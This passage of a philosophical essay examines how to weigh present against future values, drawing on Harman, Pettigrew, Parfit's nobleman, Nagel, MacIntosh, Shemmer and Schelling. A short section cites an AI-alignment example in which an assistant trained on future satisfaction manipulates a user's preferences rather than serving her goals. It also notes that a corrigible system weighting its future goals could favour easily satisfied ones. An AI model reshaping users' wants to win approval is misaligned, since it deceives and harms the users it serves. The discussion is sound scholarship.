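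These results also don't cover a change in values. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent approves a rewrite only if it can prove that the new version will do well by the agent's own measure of expected utility. A successor with different values could reason very well and still fail this test. Because the test applies the agent's present values, the agent can't use it to find out whether the successor's values are better.

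Values pose a different problem for the logical inductor. It learns because the deductive process eventually settles many of the bets, which lets traders profit from prices that turn out to be wrong. Evidence can similarly settle many of Ines's questions about inheritance. Tax records, for example, will one day show how much a higher rate raised. But suppose she could buy a share that paid 1 if it is wrong for parents to put their own children far ahead of strangers. A realist would say that the share has a definite payoff, though nobody has a theorem-prover that will determine it. On the agent-relative view, the payoff would depend on whether the younger or the older Ines settled the bet.

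## A parent who expects to be glad of the choice

Ines may be able to predict how she would feel about having a child, even though nobody can settle a bet on whether she ought to have one. Suppose she could have one this year but doesn't much want to, because she likes her evenings and her sleep. Pettigrew, who struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt, describes how some of his friends came to value time with their child more than time with their friends after becoming parents, though they liked their friends no less than before. Ines has seen this too, and she is nearly certain that she would be glad if she had a child this year. Is that a reason to have one?

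Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines arguments of this form:

1. If I do this, I'll be glad I did it.
2. Therefore, I should do it.

Harman uses such arguments herself. One evening she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and this helped her see that she should. People choosing between jobs often do something similar when they picture themselves in each one. In Harman's sense, a person is glad of a choice if, all things considered, she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. A parent who is far from cheerful at four in the morning can still be glad she had her child.

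The reasoning clearly fails if the gladness will come from a drug that makes a person happy with choices that harm her, or from misleading evidence that an expensive expedition has paid off. Harman sets these cases aside and asks whether we can rely on a later preference that will be reasonable and well informed.

### A young mother and a deaf child

A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that having a child now would make a good education much harder to get, and that being a mother would be easier when she was older. But she also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks she should wait.

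In another of Harman's cases, a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would enable him to understand speech and learn to speak. His parents expect that without it he would become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character, friendships and interests. They have deaf friends who value the lives they have had, and those friends' parents don't wish for different children. Stevie's parents can predict that they would feel the same about him. Harman thinks they should nevertheless choose the implant.

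Harman rejects the objection that love will warp these parents' judgment. A woman who had a son at fourteen can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, without wishing that her son had never existed. Harman considers this preference reasonable in itself, not just comforting.

Between the choice and the later preference, the mother comes to love her child. She need not have learned anything new or become a better judge of what is desirable. At fourteen she does not yet have the love that will later make her preference reasonable.

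She would also be glad if she waited. She might have a boy called Tommy in her twenties and be thankful that she hadn't conceived at fourteen, because he would never have existed if she had. The same form of argument would support both conceiving now and waiting. Harman agrees that this shows the reasoning is faulty, but she doesn't think it explains why. People who expect to be glad either way tend to say that they can't go wrong, but the fourteen-year-old can make the wrong choice.

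Asking which choice the parent would be more glad of would not help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly satisfied at having been sensible.

Harman's verdict on Stevie is more controversial than her verdict on the fourteen-year-old. She believes that deafness closes off more than it offers, which many deaf people deny, and Pettigrew disagrees with her analysis of the disability rights literature. But her criticism of the reasoning doesn't depend on this belief, only on the claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer a deaf child now. A deaf adult can be right to be glad of his life and to prefer it to a hearing one,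 and those who love him can be right to share that preference. It doesn't follow that they should have had it when he was a baby, because he did not yet have the character they now love.

### The counterpart of Reflection

Harman thinks a principle about desires may lie behind the faulty arguments. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference and be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts, she should have that preference now.

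Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, gives a principle of this kind a numerical form. Let D₀(X) be how strongly a person desires X today, all things considered, let D₁(X) be how strongly she will desire it at some later time, and let E₀ be her expectation today. Desire Reflection requires that

D₀(X) = E₀(D₁(X)).

The principle allows tastes to change. You can like bananas more than oranges today and know that tomorrow you will like oranges more. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch.

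A merchant could exploit someone who broke this rule. Suppose a stand outside your door gives you orange juice every morning unless you change the order. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee the day after tomorrow, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change back to juice. You will then have paid the merchant 20 cents for the juice you would have had anyway. You could foresee this and refuse to pay the first time, but Arntzenius still finds it worrying that you expect to switch.

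No merchant could do this to the fourteen-year-old, because by the time she prefers having conceived, she can no longer pay to switch back. She also doesn't break the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Arntzenius calls this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. Harman accepts that her cases don't refute a rule against doing what one will regret, since nobody in them regrets anything.

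Ines would have a better argument for having a child if she also expected to regret not having one. Harman leaves open whether gladness on one side and regret on the other would together settle a choice. They might not if some reasonable aversions have the opposite effect to love, making someone wish she had not done what was in fact best. Harman considers torture as a possible example but doubts it is one, because it doesn't seem that a mother who had to undergo torture to save her child's life could reasonably regret it.

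Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, that learning new evidence should not by itself produce a foreseeable change of desire. He supports it by imagining a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities and then learns something he may not tell you. The friend may only advise you how to act, and you should surely follow his advice. You should trust your better-informed future self for the same reason. The blog post *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof that, under suitable conditions, the principle follows from Reflection for beliefs. If you know that a later desire will be the rational response to new information, you should already have that desire on the supposition that you will have it later.

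The friend's advice is reliable because he shares your utilities. If he had since fallen in love with someone your choice affects, his advice would partly reflect that love, and you could no longer treat it simply as the advice you would give yourself if you knew more. The fourteen-year-old's older self is like the friend who has fallen in love. Harman says preferences differ from beliefs here because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, while what it is reasonable to prefer changes with whom we love.

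Some changes of this kind don't involve love. In an example from Derek Parfit, a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she would prefer the less painful one. But if she woke on Sunday unable to remember whether she'd had the Saturday operation, she would hope that she had, because the pain would be over. Some philosophers call this bias towards the future irrational. Harman argues that it need not be, since a preference can be reasonable on Sunday without having been reasonable on Thursday.

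### When gladness is evidence

Harman still defends her reasoning about the film. She will be glad she worked on her paper because working would be better, and that is also why she should work. Her future gladness is therefore a sign that working is the right choice, but it doesn't make it right.

Some invented numbers show how good a sign future gladness is that a choice is right. Suppose Ines thinks a new job is as likely to be a mistake as an improvement. She has a 0.9 chance of being glad she took it if it is an improvement, and a 0.2 chance if it is a mistake. If she somehow learns that she will be glad, the probability that the job is an improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Having a child is different because nearly all parents would be glad whether or not they had chosen a good time. If the two chances are 0.98 and 0.90, learning that one will be glad raises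 the probability that the time is good only from 0.5 to about 0.52. If the two chances are equal, it doesn't raise the probability.

The drug LSQ had this fault too, but it would have left Ines with a false belief, whereas the mother is not mistaken in loving her son. So a later attitude can be beyond criticism and still provide no evidence about the choice that led to it.

Harman counts attachment to a person as one of several defeaters, facts that stop gladness from being a good reason. Another is being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. She applies this second defeater to someone who is happy to be lazy and to challenge authority, and who knows that joining the army reserves would make her value toughness and respect for authority. Harman thinks that she should not join just because she would be glad she had. This example is less convincing than that of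 the young mother, because the recruit might come to value toughness by finding out what it is good for, and then her approval would be evidence. To judge how strong that evidence is, she would have to know whether the army will teach her something or merely accustom her to army life.

### Choices that change the chooser

Even if Ines's gladness as a parent is no evidence about whether she should have a child, the older Ines will have to live with the decision, so her wants may still matter as interests, as they did when Ines was deciding what to do with her aunt's money. But this choice also affects which wants she will have. The parent whose wants she might consider will exist only if she has a child.

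The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that such choices fall outside ordinary decision theory. In *Big Decisions* (2017), she suggests that the theory applies only to middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. Her earlier summary of the idea, *Opting*, contrasts "opting", or making a big decision that transforms oneself, with converting and drifting. Ines's expected move to the right seems to be drifting, while having a child would be opting.

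L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values personally transformative. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2021), she takes parenthood as a central example and argues that, on certain common assumptions, including some built into standard decision theory, there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice. According to Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Paul also objects that we can never adequately predict how an experience will change our outlook if we can't understand that kind of experience until we have had it.

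This objection casts doubt even on the premise that Ines would be glad. She can perhaps defend that premise by relying on what parents tell her, even if she can't imagine parenthood herself. But to weigh having a child against her present life, she needs to know roughly how much she would value each, and she can't learn that just from hearing that parents are glad.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew thinks decision theory can deal with these choices if we treat a person as a group of selves. For each outcome, the person takes a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves would place on it if it came about. She then uses her present credences about the facts to work out which option has the highest expected average, and chooses that option. Pettigrew includes past selves partly because their sacrifices may have put her where she is now.

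Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job, can use this method. In one version of Pettigrew's example, her past and present selves value life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value life in the police at 18. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
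| Joins the police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Works in conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose she gives these selves weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Joining the police then scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 18 = 5.2. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights, so she should choose conservation. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, joining the police scores 8.4, and she should do that. In general, if *w* is the weight of her future self as a police officer, joining the police scores 2 + 16*w*, which is more than 6 whenever *w* is above 1/4. Pettigrew adds that most people choose careers early, so a more realistic model would include many future selves, whose combined weight could be large.

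The calculation uses Aneri's later opinion of the life she will then be living, whereas the argument from gladness uses whether, as a police officer, she would prefer that life to conservation. Pettigrew concludes that the argument from gladness always relies on the wrong comparison. He imagines two set menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat lemon sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you eat chocolate ice cream. Only the second menu gives you the dessert you will prefer, but the first is clearly better because you will love what you eat.

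This distinction also helps with Mary's case. Suppose that if she had a fifth child, she would rate her life at 5 and a life without that child at −20. If she did not, she would rate her life at 8 and a life with a fifth child at 6. She would be glad of her choice either way, by a margin of 25 if she had the child and 2 if she did not. Pettigrew's method compares the 5 with the 8, so the larger margin does not count in favour of having the child.

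He and Harman also agree about his example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child is very likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Whichever child she has, she will later value having that child equally highly. Her later values therefore favor neither option, and she should wait because she now strongly prefers to.

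Pettigrew and Harman disagree about ordinary cases. Pettigrew thinks that even the reasoning behind an evening run is bad unless we add further premises, such as that the runner does not currently prefer to watch a film. But Harman claims only that gladness is usually a sign, though a fallible one, of a good choice, and showing that an argument is invalid doesn't refute that.

Some people expect regret whatever they do. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. She can't obey Piaf's maxim, but she can still use Pettigrew's method, because it doesn't count a self's opinion of the path she didn't take.

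### Making the later self easy to please

A person who can choose her future values can more easily ensure that she will rate her later life highly. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose the figures from Aneri's case apply to a choice between making peace with an oppressive society and campaigning against it. If she makes peace, she will stop minding the oppression and rate her life at 18. If she campaigns, society will become somewhat less oppressive, and she will rate her life at 6 throughout. With equal weights, making peace scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, against 6 for campaigning, so by this method she should make peace. Pettigrew finds such a conclusion monstrous in some cases.

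The problem can arise even if the person never sets out to change her values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. If the standard of success is her final approval, the assistant can meet it either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants, and the second may be easier. But using only her original preferences as the standard could keep her from changing her mind for good reasons.

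Alice's satisfaction is sincere, so asking her more carefully whether she is happy won't expose the problem. We have to look at how she came to approve and compare the result with what she wanted before the assistant began to influence her. A parent's love also results from the choice it leads the parent to approve of. That alone doesn't make it manipulation, but it does mean that anyone who uses the love to justify the choice is relying on a judgment the choice produced.

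The online draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* proposes Pettigrew's method for AI systems whose goals may change. Corrigible systems are, roughly, ones that let people correct them. If such a system gave some weight to its possible later goals, it would no longer judge a change to its goals solely by its current ones. But the Stoic objection would then apply, because the system could favour whatever goals were easiest to satisfy.

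Pettigrew answers the objection by giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values, at least on matters relevant to the decision. He supports this partly with Parfit's story of a young nobleman who fears losing his ideals. If Aneri came to approve of oppression, her values would be far from her present ones, so her future self's high opinion of her life would get little weight.

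Pettigrew thinks this also keeps a future self from determining the choice simply by having extreme values, since its weight will shrink as its values move further away. But the weight has to shrink fast enough. If Aneri's future self would value life in the police at 42, she should join if that self's weight is above 0.1. If it would value that life at 402, a weight above 0.01 would be enough.

A rule based on closeness also discounts improvements. Under this rule, Ines at fifteen would have given little weight to the self who now rejects her old view of loyalty. The rule discounts small changes less, such as the one Pettigrew's Giang wants. He values seriousness above everything and hopes that spending time with his friend Gail will teach him to value frivolity a little. His hope resembles what Agnes Callard calls aspiration. But becoming a parent can change someone's values a lot. If Ines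 cares little for children now, the rule gives less weight to the parent she might become the more that parent would love her child.

### Choosing the weights

The method also assumes that we can compare how strongly different selves value things. Arntzenius notes that some people think such comparisons make no sense, because numbers for desires may only represent a person's preferences at one time. If we halve all the figures for Aneri's later self in the police, they still represent the same preferences. But the 18 becomes 9, and she should join the police only if that self has a weight above 4/7, instead of 1/4. The threshold therefore has no meaning unless the different selves are on a common scale, and Pettigrew discusses several ways of putting them on one.

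Burri objects that even with a common scale, the method gives limited practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1. In the published version of the pension case, Fernando will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets after he retires. The method can support either opting in or staying out, depending on the weights. Pettigrew recommends opting in because Fernando's present values are closer to him.

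Burri then reverses the case. Fernanda would like to spend a tenth of her pension on portraits, but she knows she will want to give that money to charity once she retires. Pettigrew's argument from closeness implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda, whose values are morally better. Burri points out that Pettigrew's method can accommodate this, since he doesn't claim to have listed everything that should affect the weights. But it can accommodate many other considerations too, and she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more than useful pointers.

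Burri's suggestion would also protect Aneri from her complacent future self without penalising every large improvement. But Fernanda has to apply it before she retires. If she already accepts that giving to charity is better than buying portraits, she can side with her older self against her present wishes. If she thinks charity is a waste of money, the same rule will lead her to order the portraits.

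## A young nobleman who binds his older self

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man with much more at stake than Fernanda, who had only a tenth of her pension to commit. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. She should regard the man who later asks for her consent as only "his corrupted later self".

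Suppose she promises, and in middle age her husband no longer believes in socialism. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise. Unlike Ulysses, he is in his right mind and can explain why he wants the land.

### A promise to an earlier self

The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. There are exceptions, such as when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. But Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise, even one that was meant to rule this out. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order that contradicts this one. If he then tells them to forget the first order and retreat, they should retreat.

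If the wife accepts this and thinks her husband's judgment is sound, she can still consider herself bound only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit's account of personal identity offers such a sense. He distinguishes psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of these links. A man of sixty may be continuous with the boy he was at ten but have few direct links to him. Connectedness comes in degrees, and when a change of character or ideals has greatly reduced it, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians speak of Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England.

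The wife may therefore believe that she made her promise to the young man, and that nobody can now release her from it. She would be like someone who promised a friend, who has since died, to look after his children. Parfit adds that this is partly about her feelings, since she loves the young man she married and thinks giving in would be disloyal to him.

Parfit also thinks that weaker connectedness can reduce what a person deserves for old crimes. He suggests that a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit doesn't think this gives everyone an easy excuse. If a bank robber claimed in the afternoon that only a past self had robbed the bank that morning, Parfit replies, other people could more plausibly tell him that he did it, and they may know he is being insincere.

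The nobleman has a harder problem. He treats his older self as somebody else so that the older man can't release his wife from her promise. But if the older man is somebody else, it is strange for the young man to decide what that person will own. Parfit notices a related difficulty about promises. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but if I promise that all *my* later selves will help you, you might object that I can bind only my present self. Connectedness comes in degrees, so the older man could be too weakly connected to the young man to cancel the promise, yet connected enough for the young man to have a say over his property. But we would need some reason to think that the same degree of connection meets both conditions. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the example is more complex than Parfit realised, and that people might find his view of identity much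 harder to live by than he admits.

The promise also determines only what the wife owes, not whether the young man should have given his older self's values any weight before he signed.

### Reasons without a date

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues for giving one's future reasons weight now. He opposes the view, which goes back to Hume, that a person's reasons come from the desires she has when she acts. MacIntosh (2001) presents Nagel's argument in four steps in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*.

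1. If a person's reasons come only from her present desires, then expecting to have a desire later gives her, by itself, no reason to do anything now.
2. She could therefore have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. She could also have a reason to do something today that she will have a reason to undo tomorrow.
3. These results are absurd, and a person who acted on them would be treating her future self as less real than her present one.
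4. So reasons must be timeless. If a state of affairs will be good next year, she has a reason now to help bring it about.

Nagel's argument rules out dismissing a reason because of its date, but it doesn't show that the older nobleman's wish to keep thousands of acres is a reason. On Nagel's view, reasons depend on how good a state of affairs is, and a desire matters only if it makes some state of affairs better. If the older man will be cold, a warm house will be good for him, and the young man has a reason now to provide one. The older man's wish to keep the land provides a reason only if keeping it would be good for him. The young man can therefore accept all four steps of the argument and reply that it would be better, in any year, for the peasants to have the land.

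MacIntosh also denies that reasons must be timeless, because caring about something sometimes makes it harder to achieve. He borrows a case from Gregory Kavka in which a national leader wants to minimise harm. An enemy who can detect bluffs will probably launch a nuclear attack unless she comes to want to retaliate. Retaliating would only kill more people, but wanting to retaliate will probably prevent the war. According to MacIntosh, a timeless standard implies both that she should acquire the desire, because of its effects, and that she should not have it, because it is a desire for something terrible.

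He acknowledges that most philosophers would instead say that the leader has a good reason to make herself irrational in one respect. This doesn't seem contradictory. In any case, the nobleman is not in her position, since the peasants gain nothing if he stops caring about them.

### What a person wants or values when he acts

Parfit's present-aim theory is a rival to both Nagel's view and what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory. According to the Self-interest Theory, each person's supreme rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and he should care equally about every part of it. According to the present-aim theory, a person has most reason to do what will best achieve what he wants or values at the time, provided he knows the facts and is thinking clearly. A critical version of the theory adds that some desires may be irrational even then.

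Part of Parfit's case against self-interest theorists is that they think it matters a great deal whose life will go well, but not when. He asks why, if reasons can depend on who someone is, they can't also depend on when that person acts. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, replies that self-interest theorists need no special argument for treating persons and times differently. They might find it more natural to ignore the difference between today and tomorrow than the difference between themselves and their neighbours.

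Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory is especially implausible about desires that depend on value judgments or ideals. A wish to be warm needn't depend on any opinion about what is worthwhile. The older nobleman's wish to keep the estate is different if it rests on a belief that families should keep what they inherit, which the young man thinks is false. If the young man gave this wish weight for its own sake, he would be counting as a reason something he believes is not one. So he can consistently save money for his older self's firewood while refusing to save any for the family name.

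But a later value judgment may be evidence that the present one is wrong. The young man has never managed an estate. By middle age he may have spent twenty years among the people who work the land and watched a neighbour's gift of land leave the peasants in debt. If this is what changes his mind, he has more reason now to hesitate before overriding his later wishes that depend on value judgments than before overriding his later wish for firewood. He calls his older self "corrupted" before he knows what will cause the change. Many wishes also depend only partly on value judgments. The older man may want the house partly for its comfort and partly because he thinks his family has a right to it.

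The present-aim theory also makes it harder to criticise imprudence. Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing that he may suffer greatly for it in fifty years and hardly caring. He concludes that we can't always call such a boy irrational, and proposes that we call great imprudence morally wrong instead. Future selves, like future generations, have no vote and can't defend themselves, and we shouldn't do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people.

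This gives the older nobleman some protection, though it comes from morality rather than a requirement to be prudent. It would be wrong for the young man to leave him to starve. Whether it would be wrong to leave him without the estate depends on whether he would have been entitled to keep it, which the young socialist denies.

### A constitution for future reasons

Some philosophers who think a person's reasons come from his own concerns want to include his future concerns too. David Sobel proposes that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to make it easier to get. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that this gives future concerns too much authority. He imagines that he will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to accumulating wealth. He doesn't think such a life is wrong, but it doesn't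 attract him now, and it seems strange that he should have to start working towards its success. Sobel's general defence is that later concerns belong to the same person. Shemmer replies that this doesn't show he must act on them now, just as he needn't celebrate today the birthday he will have in ten years.

He still argues that future reasons have limited authority. In his view, only what a person cares about now is a fundamental source of reasons. But people often misjudge what they care about when they have to choose, because temptation, fear or social pressure can make a passing desire look like a serious concern. A policy of giving weight to future reasons can correct this error, so a person may be justified in treating them as present reasons.

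Shemmer's example is Ilya, who is twenty and about to drive around for two weeks with friends. He expects them to press him to speed, and he knows that such pressure can distort his sense of what matters to him. More time to think won't help, since he will have hours behind the wheel to persuade himself to speed. So he decides to treat his future reasons as very important, and he protects this policy as a constitution protects a law. If he reconsiders it on the road, he will give less weight to the desires he distrusts. Shemmer compares this to requiring a two-thirds majority instead of half the votes, which makes each vote for change count only three-quarters as much as before.

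How much authority future reasons should have then depends on how prone the person is to misjudge his concerns. If the young nobleman's socialism depends a good deal on admiring friends, he might be wise to ask what he will think once they are gone. But if he really cares more about the peasants than about his own old age, Shemmer's argument gives him no reason to listen to the landowner he will become. He could even use the same device to protect his socialism from passing influences, such as a weekend with a rich uncle.

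The difficulty is that the nobleman has to decide which of his desires to distrust, and one of them may be misleading him as he decides. Shemmer himself notes that people misled in this way wrongly believe that their thinking has not deteriorated. Ilya has read that young drivers are more likely to have an accident when their friends are in the car, but the nobleman has no comparable evidence about young socialists. Even if he adopts the policy, the older man's reasons will count only because attending to them helps the young man act on his own concerns. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that the older man has a claim in his own right.

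### Whether earlier and later values can conflict

MacIntosh doubts that a rational person ever has to choose between the authority of his present values and the authority of his later ones.

1. To value something is to have a reason to make it more likely.
2. Keeping a value usually makes its object more likely, because the person goes on working towards it. He therefore usually has a reason to keep the value.
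3. He can rationally replace it only if this doesn't reduce the chance of getting what he values.
4. Before a rational change, he has no reason to act on the new value, and after it he has no reason to act on the old one. So the two never have authority over him at the same time.

For example, a man who loves collecting peaches can rationally take up philosophy if peaches become extinct, because he can no longer get any by loving them. Occasionally, giving up a desire is the best way to satisfy it. A man who wants to attract women may succeed only when he stops wanting to, if the wish makes him unattractive.

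The nobleman's change is of neither kind. The peasants will still need land when he is fifty, and his losing interest in them won't help them get it. Judged by his present ideals, he would be irrational to give those ideals up if he had a choice. MacIntosh discusses a similar case, in which a person will inevitably lose one value and gain a conflicting one as he grows older. MacIntosh calls the change non-rational, because nobody can have a duty to avoid the inevitable. The person should act on the old value while he has it and on the new one afterwards, and he is never "bound by both".

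A person can still take the expected change into account when planning. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a woman most wants a demanding career, then a moderately demanding one, and least wants temporary jobs. She foresees a strong desire for children that would probably ruin the demanding career and leave her in temporary work. She should train for the moderate career for the sake of what she wants now, treating the coming desire as something like a force of nature that she has to work with or around.

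On this view, the young man is right to sign the document, and the older man may be equally right to hire lawyers to overturn it. Nagel thought it absurd that a person could have a reason to do what he will have a reason to undo. MacIntosh thinks this merely reflects a change in the person's values. In a note, however, he wonders whether the older man should keep serving the ideals of his youth, since they were the last values he held rationally. He leaves open whether it is rational to act on the desires that normally come with age.

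The theory also has an awkward consequence for people who improve. Imagine that the nobleman has a cousin who, at twenty, cares only about enlarging his estate. At forty, after a famine, he comes to care about the people who live on it. Losing his greed makes the estate less likely to grow, so by MacIntosh's rule the change was not rational. He can act rationally on his new concern once he has it. A realist would want to say that he acquired it by seeing a reason he had missed, but the theory rules this out.

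### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

If the young nobleman and his older self each act on their own values, they may waste a lot of money on lawyers. Arntzenius's juice drinker similarly wasted money by paying to change his order and then paying to change it back. Such losses may seem to show that a person should adopt his later preferences in advance.

Suppose a man owns A and can swap it for B. Today he thinks ending up with B would be better by 3, but he foresees that tomorrow he will think ending up with A would be better by 3. Each swap costs 1. If he swaps whenever he wants to, he pays 1 today for B and 1 tomorrow to get A back. He then has A again but is 2 poorer, so by either day's values he would have done better to do nothing.

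He could avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If he knows he will swap back, he can see that paying for B today will only leave him with A and less money, so he keeps A. Or he could precommit, for instance by paying another 0.5 for an agreement that prevents the second swap. For each day, the table counts the outcome he prefers that day as 3 and the other as 0, then subtracts what he has paid.

| | Ends with | Pays | Result by today's values | Result by tomorrow's values |
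|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps twice | A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Keeps A | A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swaps once and binds himself | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Binding himself is best by today's values, and would stay better than keeping A as long as the agreement cost less than 2. He gives tomorrow's preference no authority in either of the last two rows. When he keeps A, he is only predicting what he would do tomorrow. A man who deferred to tomorrow's preference would keep A too, so we couldn't tell the two men apart by their behaviour. When he binds himself, he overrules tomorrow's preference and still never pays to undo what he has done. The double payment therefore shows that he planned badly, but doesn't prove that he had to defer.

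But refusing to defer can still have drawbacks. If nobody sells agreements that prevent the second swap, he has to do without B. And an agreement may not hold. Suppose the nobleman thinks that a document giving away all his land has a 0.6 chance of surviving his older self's attempts to overturn it, and that if it fails, the peasants will get nothing. If he leaves his older self the house and a fifth of the land, the older man will fight less hard, and the document will have a 0.9 chance of surviving. If giving away the whole estate is worth 100 to the young man and giving away four-fifths is worth 80, the first plan is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the second is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. So he should leave the older man the house and a fifth of the land, even if he thinks a landowner deserves nothing.

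MacIntosh allows this kind of accommodation, which depends entirely on the older man's power to resist. If the document were certain to survive, the young man would have a reason to be generous only if he thought the older man's wants mattered in themselves.

### Which self an outsider should obey

The wife has to choose between two requests from the same man. In his Tanner lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) considers people in her position. He begins with an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which a blacksmith burns the stump of Captain Ahab's leg with a hot iron to close the wound. Three seamen hold Ahab down as he begs not to be burned. Hardly anyone would say they should have let him go.

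Schelling describes such people as behaving as if two selves took turns being in command. Often an outsider can easily decide which one to obey. If a drunk man asks for his car keys, his friends should refuse, and once sober he would expect an explanation if they hadn't. But Schelling comes to doubt how much these easy verdicts prove. Ahab may later thank the sailors for holding him down, but that doesn't show they were right to do it, just as a parent's later gladness didn't show that she had chosen well. Schelling says he would want the sailors to hold him down too, but he isn't facing a hot iron when he says it. He also writes about these questions only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. In the end he thinks he is taking Ahab's side against the pain, without having found a way to measure whether Ahab's life is worth the pain.

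Schelling also doubts that we should always look for the one authentic self. A patient might beg every night to be allowed to die and be relieved every day that nobody listened. Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic. The question would then be how to deal fairly with two selves that need opposite things. They can't easily strike a bargain, because they are never present at the same time. He mentions that each could appoint an attorney, though the law wouldn't recognise the agreement.

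Schelling reports a test from the philosopher Jon Elster for deciding which self is authentic. Usually only one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, who is absorbed in the present episode, and Elster proposes to count the planner as authentic. This favours the smoker who throws out his cigarettes over the one who searches the bin. It doesn't help the nobleman's wife, because a middle-aged landowner thinking about his children's inheritance plans at least as carefully as a young socialist.

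The drunk man will be sober tomorrow, but the young socialist may never return. If the wife refuses, she will probably live with a resentful husband and never be thanked. This doesn't release her from her promise, since people keep promises to the dead without expecting thanks. But she can't defend her refusal by saying that her husband will later be glad of it.

Franklin-Hall's work on dementia gives a test for whether the nobleman's wife could say she is acting in his interests by protecting what he used to value. His example is Ms. Bell, who used to care a lot about keeping heirlooms in the family and now enjoys giving them to her neighbours. When her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject. On Franklin-Hall's view, if she can no longer understand what she valued and why, she hasn't revised that value. It remains her last real verdict on the matter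 and can still bear on what is good for her, even though she cares about other things now.

The landowner can explain what drew him to socialism and why he gave it up. By this test he has revised his values, and his old ones no longer determine what is good for him. His wife would have to justify her refusal by her promise or by what the peasants stand to gain, not by his welfare.

She would get little guidance from the law as Schelling describes it. In the United States, nobody can write a will he can't later change. Someone who checks into a weight-loss camp can't authorise the managers to hold him there once he asks to leave. A binding promise needs a recipient, and the recipient can release the person who made it, so a promise to oneself has no legal force. Schelling considers allowing contracts in which one party gives up the power to release the other, an arrangement the nobleman tries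 to make privately with his wife.

Schelling sees several dangers in letting people bind themselves. The wrong self might act first, so that Mr. Hyde could oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Employers or judges might pressure people into "voluntary" restrictions. And a man who has sworn never to smoke may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well enjoy a cigarette. A good arrangement would release him but still hold people who merely crave a cigarette, and Schelling admits that this would be hard to design. He recommends only tentative experiments, with safeguards.

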